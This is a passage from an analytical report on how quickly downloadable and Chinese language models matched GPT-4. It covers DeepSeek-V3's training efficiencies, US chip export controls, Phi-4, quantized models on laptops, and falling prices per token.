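Chinese developers may have reached GPT-4's level between the two Llama releases. In Epoch AI's earlier release, DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) scored 124.4 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B (June 2024) scored 125.7, just below the 126.0 of the original March 2023 GPT-4. Epoch AI has since lowered GPT-4's score by four points and the two Llama scores by only one or two. If the Chinese models' scores changed as little as Llama's, both models now rank above the original GPT-4, and the lag on this measure is about 14 months.

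Sixteen months is the safer estimate of how long it took for a downloadable model to beat the original GPT-4 on nearly everything. The case for 13 months rests on several differences that are each within the margin of error but point the same way. By April 2024 an open-weight model could do much of what GPT-4 could do in science and mathematics, though perhaps not in difficult programming.

Neither figure would have predicted the next lag well. Llama 3.1 405B has the same ECI score as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released only ten weeks earlier. Closed models had improved slowly in the year after GPT-4, at least on this index, so Meta made up more than a year of lag with one large release.

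### What a download changes

Running Llama 3.1 405B takes about a thousandth as many chips as Meta used to train it. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights fill 810 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and a standard server holds eight of them, so the full model needs two servers, or 16 chips. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a user would have to generate about 47 trillion tokens to use as much computation as the training did.

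If Meta found a dangerous ability in Llama 3.1, it could remove the weights from its own site, but every existing copy would still work. OpenAI had more control over the March 2023 GPT-4 because it could withdraw the model from its API, and while it ran the service it could block a customer or add a safeguard for everyone. The leak of the first Llama had already shown how little control a developer keeps once other people have the weights.

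Anyone with the weights can also retrain them. Nine weeks after Llama 3 70B came out, the American group Nous Research published its own version, which scored 37% on GPQA Diamond, one point below the original. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a Llama model that it had trained further on outputs of its R1 model.

The same technique can remove safeguards. Özcan and colleagues write that this takes little money or effort, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident in ways that standard tests don't detect. Meta published a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, to screen the model's inputs and outputs, but anyone who runs a private copy can leave it out.

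The licence offers little protection either. In the autumn of 2024, according to TIME, Reuters reported that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old version of Llama. Meta's terms prohibited this, but Meta had no practical way to stop it because anyone could get the files. Days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its models.

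Governments that could not train a GPT-4-level model themselves therefore depended on decisions made in other countries to get one. Meta's release of Llama 3.1 made such a model available to all of them on the same day. They then needed only to download it and find a few servers and people able to run it. But a state that relies on downloaded models stays as far behind the leading laboratories as the developers who publish them, and it depends on those developers continuing to do so.

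Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, one day after Meta released Llama 3.1. The model scored 49% on GPQA Diamond and had a non-commercial licence. Even if Meta had kept Llama 3.1 closed, a downloadable model of about the same quality would have been available a day later. Nvidia had already released Nemotron-4 340B, which scored 42%, in June with no restrictions on use. Keeping GPT-4-level weights from the public would have required Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and the Chinese developers all to withhold their models.

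Cottier and colleagues see an advantage in the lag between closed and open models, because it gives governments and laboratories time to study a new capability before it appears in open models. For GPT-4, the lag was more than a year. But its length depends on commercial choices that can change, and Meta itself released Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, as a closed service.

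## Qwen and DeepSeek: Chinese developers reach GPT-4 level with less compute

In May and June 2024, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released downloadable models at about GPT-4's level, using roughly a twentieth and a seventh of its estimated training compute, respectively. A few weeks later, Meta beat the original GPT-4 with a model that probably took more compute to train than GPT-4 had. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, went well past GPT-4's level, and its final training run cost about $5.6 million by the company's own accounting. The United States was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so the Chinese models became a test case for whether such restrictions work.

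### Claims to match GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024

In October 2023 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that its new model, Ernie 4.0, was in no way inferior to GPT-4. Epoch AI's tables of GPQA Diamond and MATH results include no Baidu models, so they cannot be used to check his claim.

In November 2023, the start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B for download, which it had trained with about 3% of GPT-4's estimated compute. The model's score of 16% on GPQA Diamond is probably due to formatting errors like Mistral 7B's, so the ECI is a fairer measure. Epoch AI put Yi-34B at 117.4 in the earlier release of the index, level with Mixtral 8x7B and about four points below the June 2023 GPT-4. In May 2024, 01.AI announced a closed model called Yi-Large and compared it with GPT-4, but Epoch AI's two tables have no results for that model either.

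Zhipu AI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has the best-supported claim of the three. It wrote that its closed model GLM-4 "gets close to" GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI tested a version released in June 2024, which scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the June 2023 GPT-4 (33%) but clearly below the three models Zhipu had named (43% to 48%). GLM-4 had therefore caught up with the original GPT-4 about fifteen months after that model's release, but OpenAI was already selling a better model.

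GLM-4 provides little evidence about compute because its training compute is so uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at 1.2e25 FLOP, based on Zhipu's statement that it used ten trillion tokens and an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters. Epoch AI says the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Other Chinese models were still well short of GPT-4 in early 2024. DeepSeek's first large model, from November 2023, scored 21% on GPQA Diamond. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B scored 29% in February 2024, and its larger Qwen1.5-110B scored 30% in April.

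### Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

Alibaba, best known for online shopping, released Qwen2-72B on 7 June 2024 and let anyone download it. The model has 72 billion parameters, and training it on 7 trillion tokens took 3.0e24 FLOP. The table compares it with the other main Chinese models. All the GPQA Diamond and MATH scores come from Epoch AI's own tests. Epoch AI's tables have no result for DeepSeek-V3, so that model has only an index score.

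| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | Hardest MATH problems | ECI, earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13 June 2023 | 2.1e25 | 33% | 21% | 121.8 |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 6.1e23 | 16% | – | 117.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 4 February 2024 | 1.3e24 | 29% | 19% | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 1.0e24 | 42% | – | 124.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 3.0e24 | 38% | 43% | 125.7 |
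| GLM-4 (0520) | 18 June 2024 | 1.2e25 (guess) | 36% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 6 September 2024 | 1.8e24 | – | 46% | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 7.8e24 | – | 58% | 129.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 3.3e24 | – | – | 133.1 |

Qwen2-72B did at least as well as the June 2023 GPT-4 on the GPQA Diamond science questions. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, it scored twice as high as that GPT-4 and also beat the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 36%. Llama 3 70B, released seven weeks before Qwen2-72B, matched its GPQA Diamond score but solved only 22% of the hard MATH problems, despite being trained with more than twice as much compute.

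Qwen2-72B improved on Qwen1.5-72B even though both models have 72 billion parameters and an ordinary "dense" design, in which every parameter is used for every token. The biggest change was in the training text. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an increase from 3 trillion to 7 trillion tokens, with much more code and mathematics. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to filter out poor text and to write some of the new text. It also tried a looser filter, which let through 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on this larger set was not noticeably better. Alibaba therefore used the smaller, cleaner set for its larger models, which also saved compute.

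The base version of Qwen2-72B scored 84.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly below the original GPT-4's 86.4%. The version trained as an assistant scored 86.0% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with the 67.0% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Qwen2 was stronger in mathematics and short programs, the areas where Alibaba had added the most data.

The developer measured these scores itself, and outside evaluators can get very different results. Yang and colleagues list Mixtral 8x22B at 49.7% on GPQA, seven points above their own model, Qwen2. Epoch AI measured Mixtral at 33% on the Diamond questions, five points below Qwen2. The prompts and perhaps the sets of questions differed, so comparing a GPQA score from one developer's report with GPT-4's score from another's is unreliable.

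Qwen2.5-72B followed in September 2024. Alibaba kept the size nearly the same and increased the training text to 18 trillion tokens, which brought the compute to 7.8e24 FLOP, still under 40% of the central estimate for GPT-4. The model scored 58% on the hardest MATH problems, ten points above GPT-4o, and the two models are about level on the ECI (129.4 to 128.9). Alibaba matched GPT-4o four months after its release, compared with about fifteen months for the original GPT-4.

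### DeepSeek-V2

DeepSeek is an AI company with close ties to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with which it shares chips. It released DeepSeek-V2 for download on 7 May 2024, 19 days after Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture of experts with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of which are used for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens, which took about 1.0e24 FLOP (6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion). That is a twentieth of Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, but GPT-4's compute is uncertain, and the true share could be anywhere from an eighth to less than a fortieth.

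The GPQA Diamond score of 42% would put DeepSeek-V2 well ahead of the June 2023 GPT-4, but it may belong to a later model. Epoch AI ran the test through DeepSeek's online service under the name "deepseek-chat", and its MATH table uses the same name for DeepSeek-V2.5, which came out in September. DeepSeek evidently replaced the model behind that name over time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 35.3% for the May version of V2 and 41.3% for V2.5. If Epoch AI tested V2.5 or something close to it, the model that scored 42% was trained with 1.8e24 FLOP, about a twelfth of the estimate for GPT-4.

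The lower score would still place the May model about level with GPT-4 on these questions. It was weaker on general knowledge, scoring 78.2% on MMLU in DeepSeek's own test. Its ECI score falls between those of the two 2023 versions of GPT-4, and its interval overlaps with both. So DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched the original GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the compute, a little under fourteen months after GPT-4's release, but the evidence doesn't show that it was better.

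A separate comparison by Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. The longest lag fits the time from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V2. Mistral and Anthropic, which could buy any chips they could afford, took almost a year to match GPT-4, so the Chinese developers caught up only two or three months after them.

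### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek reports 59.1% for V3, 49.9% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are within about a point of Epoch AI's, which makes its V3 score more credible. V3 also beat GPT-4o, 40.5% to 33.4%, on LiveCodeBench programming problems published between August and November 2024, which are less likely than older problems to have been in the training data. V3 scored lower than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in English (24.9% to 38.2%).

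Two indexes give different estimates of how far V3 was behind the frontier. In the earlier release of the ECI, the first closed model to score higher than V3 was OpenAI's o1-preview, released three and a half months before it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus. Opus was almost ten months older, the longest lag in that analysis. The index relies on tests hard enough for today's models, and yaroslavvb warns that its ranking of the weakest, oldest models is noisy. The ECI result is more plausible, since V3 scored about 11 points higher than Opus on GPQA Diamond.

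DeepSeek published V3's design in detail. Some of the methods below reduce the number of operations, others reduce the time each operation takes, and one mainly reduces the memory needed to run the model.

DeepSeek-V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts. In each layer of a language model, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a second network processes each token separately. This second network usually holds most of the parameters. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced it with 257 smaller networks, called experts. One of these experts processes all tokens. The model scores how well each of the other 256 suits a given token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores.

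Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, therefore work on any one token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

If every parameter had worked on every token, training would have taken 6.0e25 FLOP, eighteen times the actual amount and nearly three times the estimate for GPT-4. The real saving is less than eighteenfold, because a dense model of the same size would presumably have been better. A mixture of experts also doesn't save memory, since all 671 billion parameters have to be loaded, and at one byte each they don't fit on a standard eight-chip server.

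Mixtral 8x7B had used the same idea with eight large experts, two of them active at a time, which allows 28 different pairs. Choosing eight out of 256 allows about 410 trillion combinations in principle, so each expert can specialise more narrowly. But if a few experts get most of the tokens, the chips that hold the others sit idle. To prevent this, developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts are chosen. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

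**Compressed attention memory.** While a model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. A standard design with V3's dimensions would have 128 attention heads, each storing a key and a value of 128 numbers, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576, of which 512 are a compressed summary from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and 64 are for the token's position. At two bytes per number, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token over all 61 layers. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives the same figure for V3, and 328 kilobytes for Qwen2.5-72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs about 9 gigabytes and Llama 3.1 405B about 66.

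This mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run. It explains little of V3's low training compute, although accounts of the model's efficiency often list it alongside the mixture of experts.

**8-bit arithmetic.** Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space and can in theory be processed twice as fast. This reduces the chip time needed for training without reducing the number of operations.

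But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values. Training programs usually rescale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits. One unusually large number then pushes the rest towards zero, where rounding erases the differences between them. DeepSeek divided the tables into small groups, such as blocks of 128 by 128 parameters, and gave each group its own scale, so that an unusually large number affected only its own group.

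The chips also lost precision when adding up the products, because they kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In a trial with sums of 4,096 terms, errors reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. It also kept higher precision for the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the choice of experts. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit versions.

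DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel between servers. On its own, this arrangement would have made the chips spend about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek therefore scheduled the work so that each chip processed one batch of text while sending and receiving data for another. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because connections within a server were about three times as fast as those between servers.

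During training, V3 had to predict the token after next as well as the next one, so it learned more from the same text. When DeepSeek tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, but the MMLU score fell slightly, from 67.5% to 66.6%. The method seems to help with programming, but its benefit for general knowledge seems doubtful.

Some commentators doubted that DeepSeek could have trained a model as good as V3 with 3.3e24 FLOP. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Ege Erdil calculates from this figure and the reported 55 days of training that the chips ran at about 23% of their top 8-bit speed. Meta achieved about 40% with 16-bit arithmetic on Llama 3.1, so DeepSeek's claim doesn't imply unusually efficient use of the hardware. Anyone who downloads the model can also check how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens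 it was trained on. Erdil attributes V3's lead over Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much compute, to design improvements that Llama lacked.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its well-known cost figure by multiplying the number of chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
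| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The training that turned the model into an assistant used answers from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose development cost presumably isn't in the total either.

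Estimates of the company's whole budget are far higher. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with more chips on order, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run. DeepSeek and High-Flyer used these chips for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. SemiAnalysis' server figure is almost 300 times DeepSeek's because it covers the whole fleet, while DeepSeek's covers less than two months' use of perhaps a tenth of it.

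V3's final training run should be compared with other models' final runs. Willison noted when V3 came out that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3. At $2 per chip-hour, Llama's run would cost $62 million.

When a developer doesn't publish chip-hours, Epoch AI estimates the cost from the compute, reversing the calculation it used for Mistral Large. If H100s run at 40% of their top 16-bit speed and rent for the same $2 an hour, training Qwen2-72B would cost about $4 million and DeepSeek-V2 about $1.4 million. GPT-4's estimated compute would cost roughly $30 million on these chips. Chinese developers had been training GPT-4-level models for a few million dollars since the spring, so V3's low cost was less of a break with the past than the reaction to it suggested. The change with V3 was that the same amount now bought a model better than GPT-4o.

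Willison concluded that developers could train a model that was frontier-class by 2024 standards for less than $6 million. That is true for a developer that already has the chips, the software and a team that knows which design will work. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes V3 as extremely good for the compute it used, but reports objections that some of the engineering had long been routine in high-performance computing. A newcomer reproducing V3 could skip many of the failed experiments because DeepSeek published what worked.

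### What the export controls prevented

The United States began restricting sales of leading AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. According to SemiAnalysis, the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but a slower connection to other chips. In October 2023 the US restricted the H800 too, and Nvidia turned to a weaker chip, the H20. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could legally have bought for about a year, but the company has not said when it got them.

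The controls had arguably failed by the end of 2024. Two Chinese developers had matched GPT-4 about fourteen or fifteen months after its release, and one of them, DeepSeek, had then overtaken GPT-4o with hardware that the first set of rules was supposed to make less useful. The slower connections hampered DeepSeek, which reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and had to write special software to manage the traffic. But V3's results show that good engineers could work around most of the restriction.

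Some who hold this view add that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become efficient. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, called V3 a potentially "highly impressive display of research and engineering under resource constraints". The constraints probably explain DeepSeek's work on communication between servers. They are a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's use of a mixture of experts and better training data, which save money for any developer. Mistral, which faced no controls, also used a mixture of experts.

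The other reading is that the controls came too late to affect GPT-4-level models and would matter only for larger ones. The numbers support the first half. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, GPT-4's estimated training compute would take about 17 million chip-hours, or 71 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek. Even without any gain in efficiency over GPT-4, a single Chinese company could have trained such a model on a type of chip that Nvidia had sold legally. To prevent this, the controls would have had to cover the H800 from the start.

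The same chips would have been far too few to train later American models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5.0e26 FLOP to train, though it calls the figure speculative. At V3's training speed, 10,000 H800s would need more than four and a half years to do that much computation. Chinese models have used much less compute. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 1.5e25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and it estimates 9.7e24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026. Sixteen months after V3, DeepSeek had only tripled its training compute, to less than half of the estimate for GPT-4.

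Domestic chips have not filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, and to accept higher costs on domestic ones when they can't.

It is harder to tell how much of the shortage comes from the controls. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. Part of that difference is due to funding. Anthropic can raise far more money than either company, and Zhipu and MiniMax might have bought little more compute even without the controls. Alibaba would be a better test because it can afford to buy chips on a large scale.

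If the second reading is right, Chinese models should also fall further behind as the compute needed at the frontier grows. That had not happened by the time of Epoch AI's comparison, in which the average lag was seven months, compared with fourteen for GPT-4. Chinese developers had less compute than their American rivals but had so far made up much of the difference with better methods.

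## Phi-4 and Llama 3.3: GPT-4-level results on one machine

DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train but too big for a standard eight-chip server. Earlier in December 2024, Meta and Microsoft had released models that needed far less hardware. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran on a laptop older than GPT-4, and Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was small enough to run on a gaming computer. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions and short programming problems. But Phi-4 could answer almost no questions about obscure facts, and better training has not since removed this weakness from small models.

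### Phi-4

Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 8.4e23 FLOP, or 4% of the central estimate for GPT-4. Phi-4 scored 56% on GPQA Diamond, while Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in 2023 with the same amount of compute, did no better than guessing.

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, credit the result mainly to the training text, more than half of which came from language models. Newly written exercises, discussions and solutions made up 40% of the text, and rewritten web pages another 15%. The rest was code (20%), filtered web pages (15%) and sources such as academic papers and books (10%). The newly written part contained only 290 billion unique tokens, so Phi-4 trained on it almost 14 times. The compute figure excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

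To produce the text, the team selected passages that contained a chain of reasoning and had a model turn them into exercises, then criticise and revise its own drafts. For questions collected from websites, a model wrote several answers and the team kept the most common one. It dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. The team used model-written text because people often give the result of a solution before the steps. A model that predicts one token at a time cannot work out the result first, so it learns more from a solution written in order.

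Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, its main teacher, on science questions and competition mathematics, although training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) might be expected to yield a weaker copy. In the table, the GPT-4 scores are the 2023 figures that rival developers used for comparison, and the others come from Microsoft's tests. The test procedures differed, so small differences between GPT-4's scores and the others mean little.

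| Test | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Phi-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35.7 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 52.9 | 80.4 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0 | 82.6 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | – | 63.0 | 89.3 | 84.8 |
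| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | – | 3.0 | 20.9 | 39.4 |

Leaked test questions probably don't explain Phi-4's mathematics score. Microsoft also tested the model on the American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after the company had collected the training data. Phi-4 averaged about 90 points out of 150, more than several much larger models.

Phi-4 did less well with users. In the Chatbot Arena ratings that Epoch AI collected, it has 1,258 points and the June 2023 GPT-4 has 1,275, so voters should prefer GPT-4 about 52% of the time. Abdin and colleagues admit that Phi-4 often fails to follow detailed instructions and gives long answers to simple questions, which may have lost it votes.

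Phi-4's worst result was on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts such as the margin of victory in a 1906 by-election. The score is low partly because Microsoft trained Phi-4 to admit when it did not know an answer, while the scoring formula slightly favours a model that guesses every time. But Abdin and colleagues report that small models get only 5% to 10% of these questions right, so the refusals account for only a few points of the 36-point gap to GPT-4o.

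The choice of training text also contributed. In one trial, Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on only synthetic text. The model scored 12 points higher on HumanEval than Phi-3, an earlier model of about the same size, but 15 points lower on a trivia quiz. Microsoft therefore included web pages in Phi-4's training data, although they did little to improve reasoning.

### Llama 3.3 on a laptop

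Meta said that Llama 3.3 70B performed similarly to Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost six times as large. In *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, Willison (2024) describes trying the smaller model on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory that he got in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. His first attempt used all the memory and crashed the computer. The model ran after he closed his web browser and code editor.

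The full model would not have fitted. Developers normally store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 140 gigabytes

70 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 35 gigabytes

Storing parameters with fewer bits is called quantization. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program divides the parameters into small groups and picks 16 values, evenly or unevenly spaced, for each group. If a group's parameters run from −0.08 to 0.07, steps of 0.01 cover the range, and a parameter of 0.034 becomes 0.03. The file must also record each group's scale. A 16-bit scale for every 64 parameters adds a quarter of a bit per parameter, or about 2 gigabytes in all. Some versions also keep the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. Willison's two downloads were 37 and 42 gigabytes.

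With the smaller file, memory use peaked at 40 gigabytes and the model wrote 8.7 tokens per second, probably a little faster than most people read. Quantization also increases speed, because the computer has to read essentially all the parameters from memory for every token, and at 16 bits it would have four times as much to read.

The model wrote Willison a good letter to a mayor and a good working web page, but its drawing of a pelican on a bicycle was poor. For a more systematic comparison, he looked at LiveBench, a set of regularly renewed tests, where Llama 3.3 70B averaged 49.8, level with the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo and just ahead of Claude 3 Opus (48.5). An unusually high score for following instructions raised its average. LiveBench tested the full 16-bit model, and Willison expected the version on his laptop to do somewhat worse.

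How much accuracy a model loses to quantization depends on the model and the task. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) compares five ways of quantizing Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The 8-bit versions lost little accuracy. With one 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 32% of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-72B lost almost none. Losses were greatest on very long inputs and often larger in languages other than English. Willison used different 4-bit methods, so these figures do not apply directly to his laptop, but they show that a short test in English can miss such losses.

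Long texts also need memory. Llama 3.3 accepts up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, stores 328 kilobytes for each token it processes. At that rate, a text of the maximum length would take another 42 gigabytes, and the laptop had room for perhaps a third of that.

December 2024 is also a late estimate of when a laptop could first run a GPT-4-level model. Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, has as many parameters as Llama 3.3, so the same computer could presumably have run it eight months earlier. Llama 3.3 is a much clearer example of a GPT-4-level model because it matched GPT-4 Turbo.

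### How long until a model fits on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI published a study of how far models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier. It first calculated the largest model that would fit. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, or 22.4 gibibytes (GiB), which is enough for a model with 27 billion parameters. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical for 4-bit models, the parameters take 13.6 GiB. The cache for a text of 8,000 tokens takes another 6.6 GiB, and the supporting software takes 2 GiB. The newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has room for about 40 billion parameters.

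Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best scores among models that small and another to the best scores among all models. It calculated the lag as the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (a combined score) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Chatbot Arena | 12.4 months |

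The Arena lag is the longest by five months, probably because developers tune small open models to the other tests. The lag in everyday use may therefore be longer than the benchmarks suggest.

The estimate also depends on the assumed text length. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and keeping a record of that much text takes 15 GiB of memory. On an RTX 5090, this would lower the limit from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion and exclude several of the best models in the study, which have 32 billion. The scores also come from public databases and developers' reports, which presumably used mostly unquantized models. But a user who accepts slower answers can move part of a larger model into the computer's main memory, which would shorten the lag.

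These averages mostly describe later models, and matching GPT-4 took longer. In Epoch AI's data, the first small model to match the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond was Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, in April 2024, scoring 33% to GPT-4's 31%, but it was 74 points behind GPT-4 in the Arena. Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, was the first to match GPT-4 on both measures. A model that fits on one gaming graphics card reached GPT-4's level 13 to 15 months after its release, about when much larger downloadable models did.

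### The price of a GPT-4-level answer

Most users pay for access to a model rather than run one themselves, and the price of access fell even faster than the hardware requirements. For each of several tests, Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that matched the March 2023 GPT-4. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for each output token.

| Test | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Date | Price per million tokens | Reduction |
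|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | $0.10 | 375-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | October 2024 | $0.07 | 536-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 313-fold |
| MMLU | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 208-fold |

The lowest prices are for models that, like Llama 3.1 8B, matched GPT-4 on one test but not necessarily on others. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4 on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and the Arena, so its February 2025 price of $0.18 is the safest single estimate for GPT-4-level performance. By that estimate, the price fell 200-fold in just under two years.

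Epoch AI's trend line for GPQA Diamond shows prices falling 40-fold per year. Across all the tests and levels it examined, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, and the fastest falls began after January 2024. *The Price of Progress* puts the usual decline at five- to tenfold per year, which barely overlaps with that range. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens per answer, and this may explain part of the difference. Prices also include profit, so they can fall without technical progress, although Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had caused the decline.

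### Which abilities fit into a small model

Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, analysed more than 5,000 open models in *Small models, big threats* (2026) and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri adds that developers may have tuned many of these models to the tests. But the progress extends to WeirdML's unusual programming tasks, on which Llama 3.3 70B reaches the June 2023 GPT-4's score for about $0.0014 per task, compared with about $0.60 for GPT-4.

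The model size needed to recall rare facts has not fallen in the same way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models of known size on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Larger models scored higher, and size alone explained 91% of the variation among 93 open models. Among models of the same size, scores rose by about 3 percentage points every two years, too little to distinguish from zero. They would have risen by about 31 points if the size needed for factual knowledge had fallen as fast as the size needed for other abilities.

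Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from general methods, but it has to store the year in which a particular university opened. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, and experiments suggest that a model can hold 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. Even if Phi-4 used all its parameters for facts, it could hold at most about 7 gigabytes. OpenAI never confirmed GPT-4's size, but Epoch AI's data lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would give it more than a hundred times as much room.

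Li's method may exaggerate the role of size. He dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which favours questions that rank models in the expected order. Llama 3.3 70B also scored twice as high on SimpleQA as the slightly larger Qwen2.5-72B, so size is not the only influence. Still, training alone seems unlikely to close a gap as wide as Phi-4's.

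Looking facts up can close much of the gap between Phi-4 and GPT-4o on factual questions. When Abdin and colleagues gave the models Wikipedia articles along with the questions, Phi-4 scored 58% and GPT-4o 67%, a far smaller difference than on SimpleQA. A small model's weak recall therefore matters less to someone who uses it with a search engine or with an encyclopaedia saved on the same computer.

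Phi-4's weakness with long inputs is harder to compensate for. In a test of ranking documents by relevance, its score fell from 65 to 54 when the input grew from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, its maximum. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each lost about one point.

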